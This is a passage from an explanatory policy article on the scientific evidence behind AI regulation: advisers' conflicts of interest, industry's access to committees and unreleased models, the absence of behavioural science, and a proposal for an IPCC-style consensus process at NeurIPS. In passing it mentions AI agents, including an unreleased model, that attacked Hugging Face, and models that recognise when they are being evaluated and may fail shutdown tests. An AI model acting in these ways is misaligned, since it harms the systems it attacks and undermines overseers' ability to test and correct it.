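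None of this shows that either document is biased. Dozens of other scientists worked on them, Bengio was warning about these risks before LawZero existed, and public grants do not depend on an AI company's goodwill. But readers should know about the interest, just as they should know when a company pays for a study.

Bengio also campaigns in public. On 23 September, he accused the leading companies of offering "no convincing technical solutions" to risks they admit (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He has called for treaties and institutions like those for nuclear weapons. The international report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views, but officials may still find it hard to separate its neutral summary from his advocacy.

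Companies have at least as much access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also addressed the Security Council that week, according to El Cronista's *UN*. Migineishvili and colleagues found that of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's AI committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups, although the committee had promised to prioritise underserved communities.

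People also move between advising and industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led California's 2025 panel and has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates. An expert who hopes for such a job has a reason to go easy on companies, and outsiders can't tell whether that affected the advice. A later job does not show that earlier advice was slanted, and companies benefit from employing people who understand public policy. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while auditing it. Governments could ask their expert advisers to make a similar promise for a limited period.

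#### Access to the newest models

Independent scientists also have less to study than company researchers. Bengio's team reports that the cost of training the largest models has been growing about 3.5-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate, so universities cannot repeat the work. Leading companies also have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model, according to the Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Scientists studying its behaviour depend largely on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators disclose.

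A university team that tests a public model learns little about unreleased ones, whether or not it finds signs of dangerous behaviour. This limits sceptics and worried researchers equally. Some of the independent evidence that lawmakers ask for about the most capable systems can be gathered only if the companies allow it.

#### Missing disciplines

Computer scientists and lawyers provide most of the research behind the laws on controlling AI. At a UK workshop of 13 researchers, regulators and people from civil society and industry, participants argued that behavioural scientists should play a larger part. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) reports that some risks develop gradually, as people come to rely on an AI system or grow attached to it. An assessment before release cannot detect changes that appear only after months of use.

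Britain's competition authority has already used behavioural experiments to show how default settings shape people's choices on Apple and Google devices. For AI, Pi and colleagues want studies that follow users over time and regularly updated reviews of the evidence. Long-term studies could also test whether people who oversee an AI agent are as alert after a year as on the first day, which matters for any law that relies on human oversight.

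Participants at the workshop seldom disagreed. Pi and colleagues think this was partly because most participants studied AI safety or criticised AI, and few were building AI tools. New Jersey's committee had the opposite imbalance. Both groups would have learned more by including people who disagreed with them.

### A conference as the voice of a field

Bommasani thinks that researchers generate evidence and the international report brings it together, but no body works out what AI scientists as a whole agree on. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, to do this. It had more than 16,000 attendees in 2024 and received over 25,000 papers in 2025. He argues that a process run there would be legitimate because so many scientists could take part, and credible to policymakers because of the conference's reputation. He considers the international AI summits too political for this. In 2023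 the US vice-president used the summit to talk about threats to humanity, and in 2025 the next vice-president said he had not come to discuss safety.

The model is the IPCC, which has produced six major assessments of climate science since 1988. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who work in three groups and reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they say so in standard terms for uncertainty and publish the dissenting comments. Bommasani does not expect AI researchers to agree on everything and wants NeurIPS to begin with small trials.

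The IPCC takes about five years to produce each assessment. An AI version would have to answer narrow questions quickly, because the international AI report's description of agents was out of date within five months. Bommasani wrote the proposal before the UN panel existed. He later added that the panel's function was still unclear and that opposition from President Trump might endanger it. The panel has since published two documents, which weakens the case for a separate process, though its 40 members cannot claim to speak for the whole field.

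Industry influence is the most serious objection. AI companies provide much of NeurIPS's funding, and their staff attend in large numbers and help lead it. Bommasani believes NeurIPS can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But while a reviewer can step aside from judging a colleague's paper, a large share of attendees work for companies with a stake in whether the law should restrict the most capable models.

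The proposal would suit technical questions, such as whether a shutdown test is reliable or how often models recognise that they are being evaluated. It would suit questions about acceptable risk much less well, because computer scientists have no special authority over those and many of the people who would bear the risk will never attend the conference.
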